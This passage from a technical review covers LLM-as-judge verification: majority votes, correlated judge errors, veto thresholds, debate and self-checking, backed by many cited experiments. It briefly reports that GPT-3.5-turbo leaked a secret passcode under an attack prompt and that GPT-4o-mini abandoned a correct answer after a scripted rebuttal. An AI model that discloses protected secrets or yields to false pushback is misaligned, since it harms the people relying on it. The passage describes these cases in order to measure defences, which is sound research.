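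Other judges are less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used the majority of 50 verdicts as a reference and found that a single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. Three calls were enough for 90% agreement on average, and 11 for 95%. It recommends at least 10 to 20 calls where high confidence matters. However, these figures only measure whether the judge agrees with itself. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority of 50 calls will accept it almost every time.

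### When more judge calls lower precision

Voting changes a judge's true-accept and false-accept rates separately. Let T_k and F_k be those rates for a majority of k calls. If a share p of the candidates is correct, the precision ceiling, which limits what drawing more candidates can achieve, is

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k).

Iyengar showed that k calls lower this ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

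F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

that is, when voting multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Suppose half the candidates are correct and each judge call accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9. The table compares wrong answers that most calls accept (q = 0.7) with wrong answers that fewer than half accept (q = 0.4).

| Judge calls | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (q = 0.7) | Precision | Wrong answers accepted (q = 0.4) | Precision |
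|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 78.4% | 55.4% | 35.2% | 73.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

When q, the chance that one call accepts a wrong answer, is 0.7, going from one call to a majority vote of three multiplies true accepts by 1.08 and false accepts by 1.12, so precision falls. With unlimited calls, the vote accepts every answer and the check becomes worthless. When q is 0.4, adding calls removes wrong answers, and precision rises toward 100%.

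A higher false-accept rate doesn't always lower precision, because repeated calls can also raise the true-accept rate. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of the candidates are correct and unlimited calls raise the false-accept rate from 47% to 60%. If each call accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, the true-accept rate rises from 60% to 100% and precision improves from 46.0% to 52.6%. But if the judge accepts the same nine in ten correct answers on every call and always rejects the rest, repetition cannot raise the true-accept rate, and precision falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

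Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges about answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a judge picked at random, so a majority of nine calls mostly reflected the eight judges' collective verdict.

| Measure | MATH-500, one call | MATH-500, nine calls | Change on GPQA from nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% | Multiplied by 1.07 |
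| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Average precision ceiling | About 72% | About 72% | From 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, nine calls increased false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. They lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the questions, but it rose by more on the others, so the average stayed level. The eight additional calls per candidate changed the rate at which the system submitted a correct answer by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

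A majority vote over nine calls worked much better on GPQA, where it removed a quarter of the false accepts. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. The share of questions for which the system submitted a correct answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. The benefit grows with the number of candidates because precision becomes the main limit when there are many.

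These gains come from comparing systems with the same number of candidates, so the nine-call system uses more compute. Iyengar also tested a fixed total budget, counting each judge call the same as generating an answer. Extra judge calls then meant fewer candidates, and the best allocation was between one call and nine. On GPQA, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below that allocation, and always making one scored 2.6 points below it.

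### Correlated errors and effective votes

Using different models as judges should help if they make different mistakes. Otherwise, the extra verdicts add little information.

A common way to measure this converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. Mark each judge's verdict on each item as right or wrong, and let c be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average error of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. The two are equal when

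n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c),

which is the effective number of votes. With c = 0, a panel of nine is worth nine votes, and with c = 1 it is worth one. No matter how many judges the panel has, it can never be worth more than 1/c.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five of the judges would be equivalent to 1.96 votes, and adding similar judges without limit would raise the total only to about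 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges kept their own error patterns but made their mistakes independently. It reached about 94% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72.0%.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
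|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

The panel did worse than its best member on three of the four tasks and tied on the fourth. On the first set, the panel's accuracy rose at least slightly when any one of six of the nine judges was removed, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gained only 0.2 points. Asking them to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

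The sentence tasks may overstate how much the judges err together. Human annotators often disagreed about the labels, and if the models share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, the method counts it as a shared error. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, had the lowest result of the four.

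Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for the task and the models' ability. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for e-commerce data, the difference was larger, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges included the same models under different prompts, which probably raised the within-family figure.

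Newer judges may share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, those figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.2, about half of what Kohli measured but still more than chance would produce. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient.

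Li and Hai calculated how much error remains when the panel grows without limit. In their model, each verdict depends on a score that has one part common to all the judges and one part specific to each. Adding judges averages out the specific parts but not the common one. If a single judge is right with probability p above one half, and the scores of two judges have correlation ρ, the error of a very large majority approaches

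Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges from different families, ρ was about 0.6 on average, across fact checking, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. With judges that are right 80% of the time, even an infinite panel would then be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. (A score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37 for such judges, close to Kohli's figure.)

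In this model, a larger panel still does better than an average member. But Kohli's panels did worse than their best member, while the panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better than every one of its members, despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. The effective number of votes therefore isn't enough to tell whether a panel is worth having. It describes how much the average of the votes fluctuates, but accuracy also depends on the share of items on which most judges are wrong.

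Two panels with equally accurate judges and nearly the same effective number of votes can gain differently from majority voting. Consider two invented panels whose judges are each right 80% of the time. In the first, each judge is right with probability 0.95 on three quarters of the items and 0.35 on the rest. In the second, each is right with probability 0.89 on nine tenths of the items and never on the rest. Nine judges are worth about 2.1 independent votes in the first panel and 2.0 in the second. But a majority of nine is right 79% of the time in the first panel, slightly less often than one judge, and 90% of the time in the second. The first panel has more items on which most judges are wrong, and adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those items.

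Correlated errors and questions on which voting backfires both reflect the fact that some items mislead most of the voters. To tell whether more votes will help, a developer needs to know how many such items there are, and the average correlation only narrows the possibilities. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) works out how far it narrows them for yes-or-no decisions. Two calls per example, on a set with known answers, are enough to calculate the highest and lowest gain that any number of votes could bring. On two language tasks, these limits separated settings where voting had a worthwhile gain from those where it had little.

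### Close votes

An average over all items can also hide a benefit that occurs on only a few, which is why Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, objects to relying on the effective number of votes.

Shu had seven judges decide, without running the code, whether 3,241 short programs were correct. The panel was right 82.4% of the time. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the test suite. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The effective number of votes did not reflect this gain, falling slightly from 2.61 to 2.57.

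The whole gain came from votes of 4 to 3. Replacing one vote shifts the count by at most one, so it cannot overturn a majority of 5 to 2 or larger. These close votes made up 16.2% of the total, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 points. On a smaller set of harder programming problems, accuracy on close votes rose by 23.3 points.

In one case, a program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n above 1, it returned 18 × 10^(n−2), which is correct. For example, there are 18 such two-digit numbers. The panel rejected the program by 4 votes to 3, and one judge gave its own incorrect derivation. The program passed the tests, and that result reversed the verdict.

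The panel was wrong on 38% of close votes and about 14% of the others, so close votes are a good place for extra effort. Running the tests only on close votes gives the same verdicts as always replacing a vote with the test result, with about a sixth of the test runs. Accuracy rose further, to 85.6%, when the test result always replaced a vote from the majority side, which lets the tests decide every close case.

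The objection does not undermine Kohli's main finding, because the useful evidence came from running code, not from another language model. The tests also had an unusual advantage because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full test suite. Part of that suite could therefore miss errors but never reject a correct program. On close votes, the panel tended to make the opposite mistake and reject correct programs, because several judges were too strict. One rejected more than half of the programs, although 80% were correct. A verifier that also rejects correct answers might help much less.

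One more vote also could not have corrected most of the panel's errors, since 370 of its 569 mistakes came with majorities of 5 to 2 or larger. The partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo, 87.2%, so each was more accurate than every version of the panel. Restricting the tests to close votes saved almost no time, since a test run took 49 milliseconds and a judge call 5.7 seconds.

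## Resolving conflicting judgments

A system can settle disagreements between checks by taking a majority vote, rejecting an answer if any checker marks it wrong, requiring a set number of approvals, having a model merge several answers into one, or having the models debate. The same verdicts can raise or lower accuracy depending on which rule the system uses.

### Vetoes and approval thresholds

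Suppose ten checkers each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, independently. If a single rejection vetoes an answer, a correct answer passes all ten checkers only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. But even if each checker accepts 70% of wrong answers, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of them pass all ten.

Both figures change when the checkers share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models juries made of one repeated judge by giving each item its own chance of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution. The same model works for acceptance. If a checker accepts with average probability q, and the verdicts of two checkers have correlation ρ, all n accept with probability

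Π (qs + i) / (s + i), multiplied over i from 0 to n − 1, with s = 1/ρ − 1.

The table applies this to the ten checkers.

| Approvals required | Correct answers passed, independent | Wrong answers passed, independent | Correct answers passed, ρ = 0.4 | Wrong answers passed, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 70.5% |
| 8 of 10 | 98.8% | 38.3% | 92.7% | 55.3% |
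| 10 of 10 (veto) | 59.9% | 2.8% | 83.6% | 31.2% |

When checkers' errors are correlated, a veto rejects fewer correct answers than when they are independent, but it accepts eleven times as many wrong ones. If 80% of the generator's answers are correct, precision is 84% with one checker, 91% with a veto by ten correlated checkers and 99% with a veto by ten independent ones.

The right threshold depends on how many correct answers it is acceptable to reject. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) caps the share of correct proofs that a rule may reject at 0, 5 or 10%, and replaces any rule that exceeds the cap with one that accepts everything. The veto in the table exceeds all three caps. Requiring eight approvals meets the 5% cap if the checkers are independent, but only the 10% cap if they are correlated.

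Letting a minority reject an answer makes most sense when judges rarely object. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote among 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. When four objections were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid outputs. Most invalid outputs still passed because too few judges saw the fault. Counting objections also differs from counting approvals when a judge returns no verdict. The missing verdict has no effect if rejection requires four objections, but it counts as an objection if acceptance requires eleven approvals out of 14.

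When a system generates a new answer after each rejection, the main drawback of a strict threshold is the extra model calls. Watts and Sokol analysed such a system in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, with k approvals required from n calls to the same checker. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is 1 minus precision, which is calculated using the rates at which correct and wrong responses pass the whole vote.

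The test used one mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini solved it and was then told, in a scripted rebuttal, that a wrong answer was correct. After the rebuttal, it answered wrongly 62% of the time. Each checker accepted 73% of the correct responses and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, the share of wrong responses fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked response.

Watts and Sokol describe the rule as four approvals out of six, but with that threshold their calculation predicts that only 3.7% of accepted responses would be wrong. The 15.5% they report as their prediction fits a threshold of three, as does the 42% of responses that passed. If the threshold was three, a stricter rule could have done much better than the trial suggests.

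In a second test, GPT-3.5-turbo revealed a secret passcode in 22% of unchecked responses to an attack prompt. It revealed the passcode in 3.2% of accepted responses, and one of 137 rejections was mistaken.

This calculation is too optimistic at strict thresholds because it treats all wrong responses alike. The wrong responses that survive many checks are those the checker is most likely to approve. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled response its own approval rate, the estimated cost of reaching one failure in a trillion rose from 50 to 109 times the cost of an unchecked response on the mathematics problem, and from 41 to 160 times on the passcode task. These extrapolations go far beyond what 1,000 trials can test. They also require at least one correct response to have a higher approval rate than every wrong one.

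Repeating a check under a veto helps little if each run finds the same faults. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, counting any objection from any run. One check of the whole proof found 54% of the errors. Further runs found almost no more, so the objections they added were mostly false. The block method found 66% in one run and 71% with repeats. On the 100 research papers described earlier, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini.

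### Critics that disagree about a proof

Two copies of a model can reach opposite verdicts because they have seen different things. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another copy criticises each draft. The critic remembers earlier drafts, although the system resets its memory every three rounds. Once this critic accepts a proof, a second critic with no memory of the drafts must accept it too.

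The system attempted ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge. On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted the proof at seven points, and the fresh critic rejected it each time. Human referees later judged that the proof needed major revisions. The critic with a memory may have become lenient after seeing the author's responses to its objections, but one problem is not enough to establish this.

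A fresh critic does not help when every copy of the model misses the same error. On problem 8, the system accepted a wrong proof that relied on a claim its references did not support. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again, it rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after it was given a human solution.

On problem 3, the critic made the opposite mistake and rejected every draft, although the referees judged the submitted proof correct up to minor revisions. If the system had withheld everything its critics rejected, it would have lost one of its six successes. Of the nine problems on which the system produced a proof, it solved six at about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four at about $12 per problem. The extra successes may not all be due to the critics, since the system also consulted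 other models and ran computations.

### Merging answers or selecting one

The earlier result on tool use, where accuracy fell when a judge wrote out the majority answer but rose when it selected an existing one, is part of a wider comparison. Ro and colleagues tested both methods on five benchmarks, using either their specialised judge or the general model Llama-3-8B. DROP and HotpotQA contain questions about texts, GTA tests tool use, and HumanEval and MBPP test coding.

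| Method | DROP | HotpotQA | GTA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0% | 74.5% | 65.8% | 60.8% | 44.5% |
| Judge writes a merged answer | 58.0% | 70.5% | 39.7% | 65.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3-8B writes a merged answer | 55.0% | 68.0% | 50.4% | 65.9% | 52.0% |
| Judge selects an answer | 62.0% | 75.5% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3-8B selects an answer | 63.0% | 76.0% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 57.4% |

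Selection beat merging in all ten comparisons and always improved on the unchecked answer. Merging helped only on the two coding benchmarks, where it gained 4 to 8 points. Selection also uses fewer output tokens, since the model needs only one to identify its choice.

The general model wrote better merged answers on tool use and coding, which fits Ro and colleagues' view that the judge's specialised training made it neglect format. But it still lost 15.4 points on GTA, while the judge lost 26.1, so specialisation explains at most about 11 points of the judge's loss. The prompt's instruction to return just the answer without any additional text may also have contributed.

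Merging answers can work well when formatting is not an obstacle. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested mixture-of-agents on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. In this method, several copies of Llama-3.1-70B answer a question, further layers of copies read those answers and write new ones, and a last copy merges the results. The program then takes the option the model assigns the highest probability, so a badly formatted reply cannot cause a wrong answer.

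The best mixture got 71.4% right, compared with 68.7% for self-consistency and 64.3% for a single answer. Both the mixture and the best self-consistency result used up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. The mixture's advantage over self-consistency is probably somewhat overstated, because Wunderlich and colleagues picked the best of several configurations on the same questions.

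### When debate raises or lowers accuracy

In the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, a debate among four copies of a model reached 70.0% accuracy, 1.3 points above self-consistency at similar cost. With 1,000 questions, that lead could be due to chance. Adding more copies lowered the debate's accuracy.

A much larger comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), found that debate had no advantage over voting. It tested 23 open models on 100 questions per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a majority vote among nine independent answers.

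| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Voting improves on a single answer at least as much as debate does. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models reread one another's answers. When different models debated, they scored 1.04 points below a vote among the same models. These debates corrected more answers than they made wrong, so the lower score shows only that voting made better use of the samples. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found little average difference at equal budgets, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

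Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long transcripts sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model could read, and no warning appeared when this happened. Debate had scored 1.8 points below voting, and correcting the fault removed that gap.

Other experiments found that debate lowered accuracy even compared with the same models' votes beforehand. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had ten teams of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, debate for two rounds on three tasks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 team-task combinations. The largest fall was 12.0 points, for one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU, and the largest rise was 5.6 points, for a team with one of each model, also on MMLU. The accuracy of a team of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less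 than a point on every task.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reading other answers from that of revising. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and revised their answers twice, and then a vote decided the final answer. Before revising, each copy saw only its own previous answer, that answer plus solutions to unrelated problems, or the other copies' solutions to the same problem. The table shows the final accuracy.

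| Model and benchmark | One answer, no revision | Own answer only | With unrelated solutions | With peers' solutions (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
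| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate never beat private revision, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, the differences between the two methods could be due to chance, but Ministral did worse with debate on GSM-Hard by more than chance would explain. In that debate, the copies of Ministral abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. At those rates, debate would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 13% of the initial answers were correct.

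Judges can also debate a verdict. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% accuracy after debating, compared with 87.81% for a single judge. The loss in accuracy came only from cases where the judges initially disagreed, and in 35 to 40% of those cases a correct judge changed its verdict in response to wrong arguments. This pattern is partly due to the design, because the debate stopped whenever the judges agreed.

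Restricting debate to uncertain cases can avoid some of these losses. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) starts a debate only if the model has low confidence in its first answer, and shows each model how confident the others are. With Llama-3.3-70B on StrategyQA, 87% of changed answers went from wrong to right.

### Conflict or weak verifiers

Ro and colleagues suggested that conflicting judgments cause some of the losses from checking. But judgments usually conflict when questions are hard and verifiers are weak, and either of those could cause the same losses.

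Judges err more when they disagree. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven judges assess 600 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 closest votes and 85.5% of the others. Shu found that on close votes, the panel rejected correct programs more often (33.7%, up from 7.5%) and accepted wrong ones more often (53.6%, up from 39.1%). Conflict cannot have caused these errors, because the judges never saw one another's verdicts. More likely causes are harder programs and the overly strict judges on Shu's panel.

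A better test keeps the conflict the same and changes the verifier. Agrawal and colleagues had different verifiers settle the same disagreements among sampled answers. Accuracy rose when gpt-oss-120b was the verifier and fell when the small generators checked their own answers. If conflict alone caused the loss, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. This is strong evidence that weak verifiers contribute to the loss.

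Accuracy also depends on how a system resolves the conflict. In Ro and colleagues' comparison on GTA, accuracy rose when the judge selected an answer and fell when the same judge wrote one. Disagreement among the sampled answers cannot explain that difference.

Bertalanič and Fortuna, who kept the model and the questions the same, provide the best evidence that other judgments can themselves do harm. Ministral lost 17.0 points on GSM-Hard when it read unrelated solutions, which contain no judgment on the question, and a further 10.6 points when it read its peers' solutions instead. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.4 points lower with peers' solutions than with unrelated ones. So the content of other answers can lower accuracy, but much of Ministral's loss came from having more text to read. The experiment does not separate peers that disagreed with a model from peers that agreed with it.

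Models sometimes keep their answers when others disagree. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study with logic puzzles, models that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Success depended on whether the group could overturn a wrong majority.

Resolving conflict through debate seems to raise accuracy only slightly, which suggests that conflict itself is not the main cause of errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested debates among three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. After three rounds, accuracy was 1.2 points above the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points above it for Llama, which could be chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than when the copies revised their answers privately.

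Much of this agreement came from copying the majority. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. With Qwen, 65% of the answers that changed during debate were settled before the model wrote any reasoning of its own, compared with 22% in private revision.

In longer debates, 94 to 99% of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous by the twelfth round, compared with about 36% under private revision. By then, the three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes. Debate therefore removes a useful warning. A system that counts votes before the debate can run tests on the close cases, but few votes are still close afterward.

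## How the effect differs by task and by model pairing

Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. Solving a Sudoku may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or box. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the goal is to find a setting of true-or-false variables that makes every clause of a logical formula true. With 30 variables there are about a billion settings, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses once.

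For other questions, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. To check the claim that a war ended in 1648, a verifier without a reference source can only answer the question itself and compare. Its true-accept rate is its own chance of answering correctly, and its false-accept rate is the chance that it makes the same mistake as the generator. A model that checks its own answers this way may well repeat its mistakes.

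*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) links tasks with quickly checked answers to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. It also describes tasks on which people disagree about what makes a good answer.

Recognising a fact can still be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could produce the facts, and later training on unrelated material damaged recall more than recognition. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real share prices and basketball scores.

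Self-checking may still fail despite this gap, because the wrong answers in those tests came from outside the model, whereas a model that checks itself has to reject an answer it has just produced. Recognition also failed when a fact changed. After training on the new version, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### Which tasks gain most

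Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the generator's accuracy. The gain was larger on Sudoku, 3SAT (a Boolean satisfiability problem), GSM8K and AIME (a high-school mathematics competition) than on matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, GPQA and two parts of MMLU (a test of academic knowledge).

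This mostly fits the distinction between quick checks and recalled knowledge. However, the puzzles needed little search, since the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells and the formulas had at most eight variables and eight clauses. Harder puzzles might show a larger advantage for checking. Matrix multiplication requires no recalled facts, but the obvious way to check a product is to compute it again.

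Verifier gain also depends on how often the generator is right, which complicates comparisons between tasks. For fixed true-accept and false-accept rates τ and f, the gain is largest when the generator's accuracy is

p = √f / (√τ + √f),

where it reaches (√τ − √f) / (√τ + √f). With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the gain peaks at 27 points when the generator is right 37% of the time. The same verifier gains 15 points if the generator is right 10% of the time, and 6 points if it is right 90% of the time. A small gain on a task therefore doesn't prove that its answers are hard to check.

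Lu and colleagues found that when one model checked another's answers, the gains were larger on tasks the generators solved more often. When models checked their own answers, the gains were small on every task and essentially unrelated to how often the generators solved the task.

### Question difficulty and model strength

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated easy questions from hard ones, which a dataset average mixes together. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers, on questions covering mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model attempted each question 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate to measure difficulty.

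Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easy questions than on hard ones, while the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. This is probably because verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate. On hard questions their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct candidates. GPT-4o made this kind of error in 39.1% of its mistaken rejections on hard problems.

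The generator's strength mainly affected how many wrong answers the verifier accepted. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems don't explain the gap. Weak generators more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer. Strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Iyengar's results with reward models and test suites are consistent with this pattern.

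A verifier can therefore help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

The value of a stronger verifier depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off. In one range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Being able to solve a problem was also not enough to spot a subtle error in another solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but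 their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the smaller, cheaper Qwen2.5-7B as filters. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators, but in these cases neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, balanced accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than a coin toss. This can happen when the verifier solves the question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and, if the two models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly, accepts half of the wrong ones, so balanced accuracy is 25%. In general, this method is worse than a coin toss when the verifier answers correctly less often than random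 guessing would. With ten options, a verifier that is always wrong still reaches a balanced accuracy of 44%, because two mistakes rarely coincide.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found larger gains on easier tasks. But they compared whole tasks, while Zhou and colleagues compared individual questions grouped by difficulty. If the gain is largest at medium difficulty, it can rise with accuracy across a set of mostly hard tasks and still shrink on the easiest questions.

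### Own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues compared how well models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They treated the versions of a model before and after its final training as different families. The gain was smallest for self-checking, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families.

Stronger models benefited less from checking themselves. Qwen3 models and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more. Models that were better at solving the tasks tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. When models checked answers from a different model family, the better solvers had slightly lower false-accept rates.

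Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance explained this by comparing the solutions of 12 models, which formed 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. They measured similarity using numerical representations of the text. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The gain fell significantly as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relation. A different measure, based on the probability one model assigned to another's text, gave the same result for pairs from different families.

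Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems. The trained models were better at solving problems and much better at checking answers from other model families. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and the gain from self-checking fell.

One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The presence of these phrases doesn't mean the checks were useful, and Long and colleagues found that most rechecks merely confirm an earlier result. But if a model misses an error in one check, it may well miss it in another.

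Part of the advantage of checking across model families could come from easier errors and more room for improvement, rather than from differences in how the models reason. When a strong model checks itself, the generator makes few errors, and those errors are hard to detect. When the same model checks other families, many of the generators are weaker. The similarity analysis doesn't fully remove this problem, because models of similar ability may also produce similar solutions.

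The loss from reasoning training also isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues trained small models specifically to judge their own solutions, and the models got better at it.

### Medical image questions

A fairer test of self-checking gives every verifier the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models, some general and some with medical training. The models answer questions about medical images, such as where a lesion is or which organ a scan shows.

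The models were poor at checking their own answers, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones across five datasets. Their balanced accuracy averaged about 56%, so they accepted correct answers only about 11 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If a generator is right 41% of the time, the average for these models in one test, filtering with such a verifier would raise accuracy by at most 3 or 4 points.

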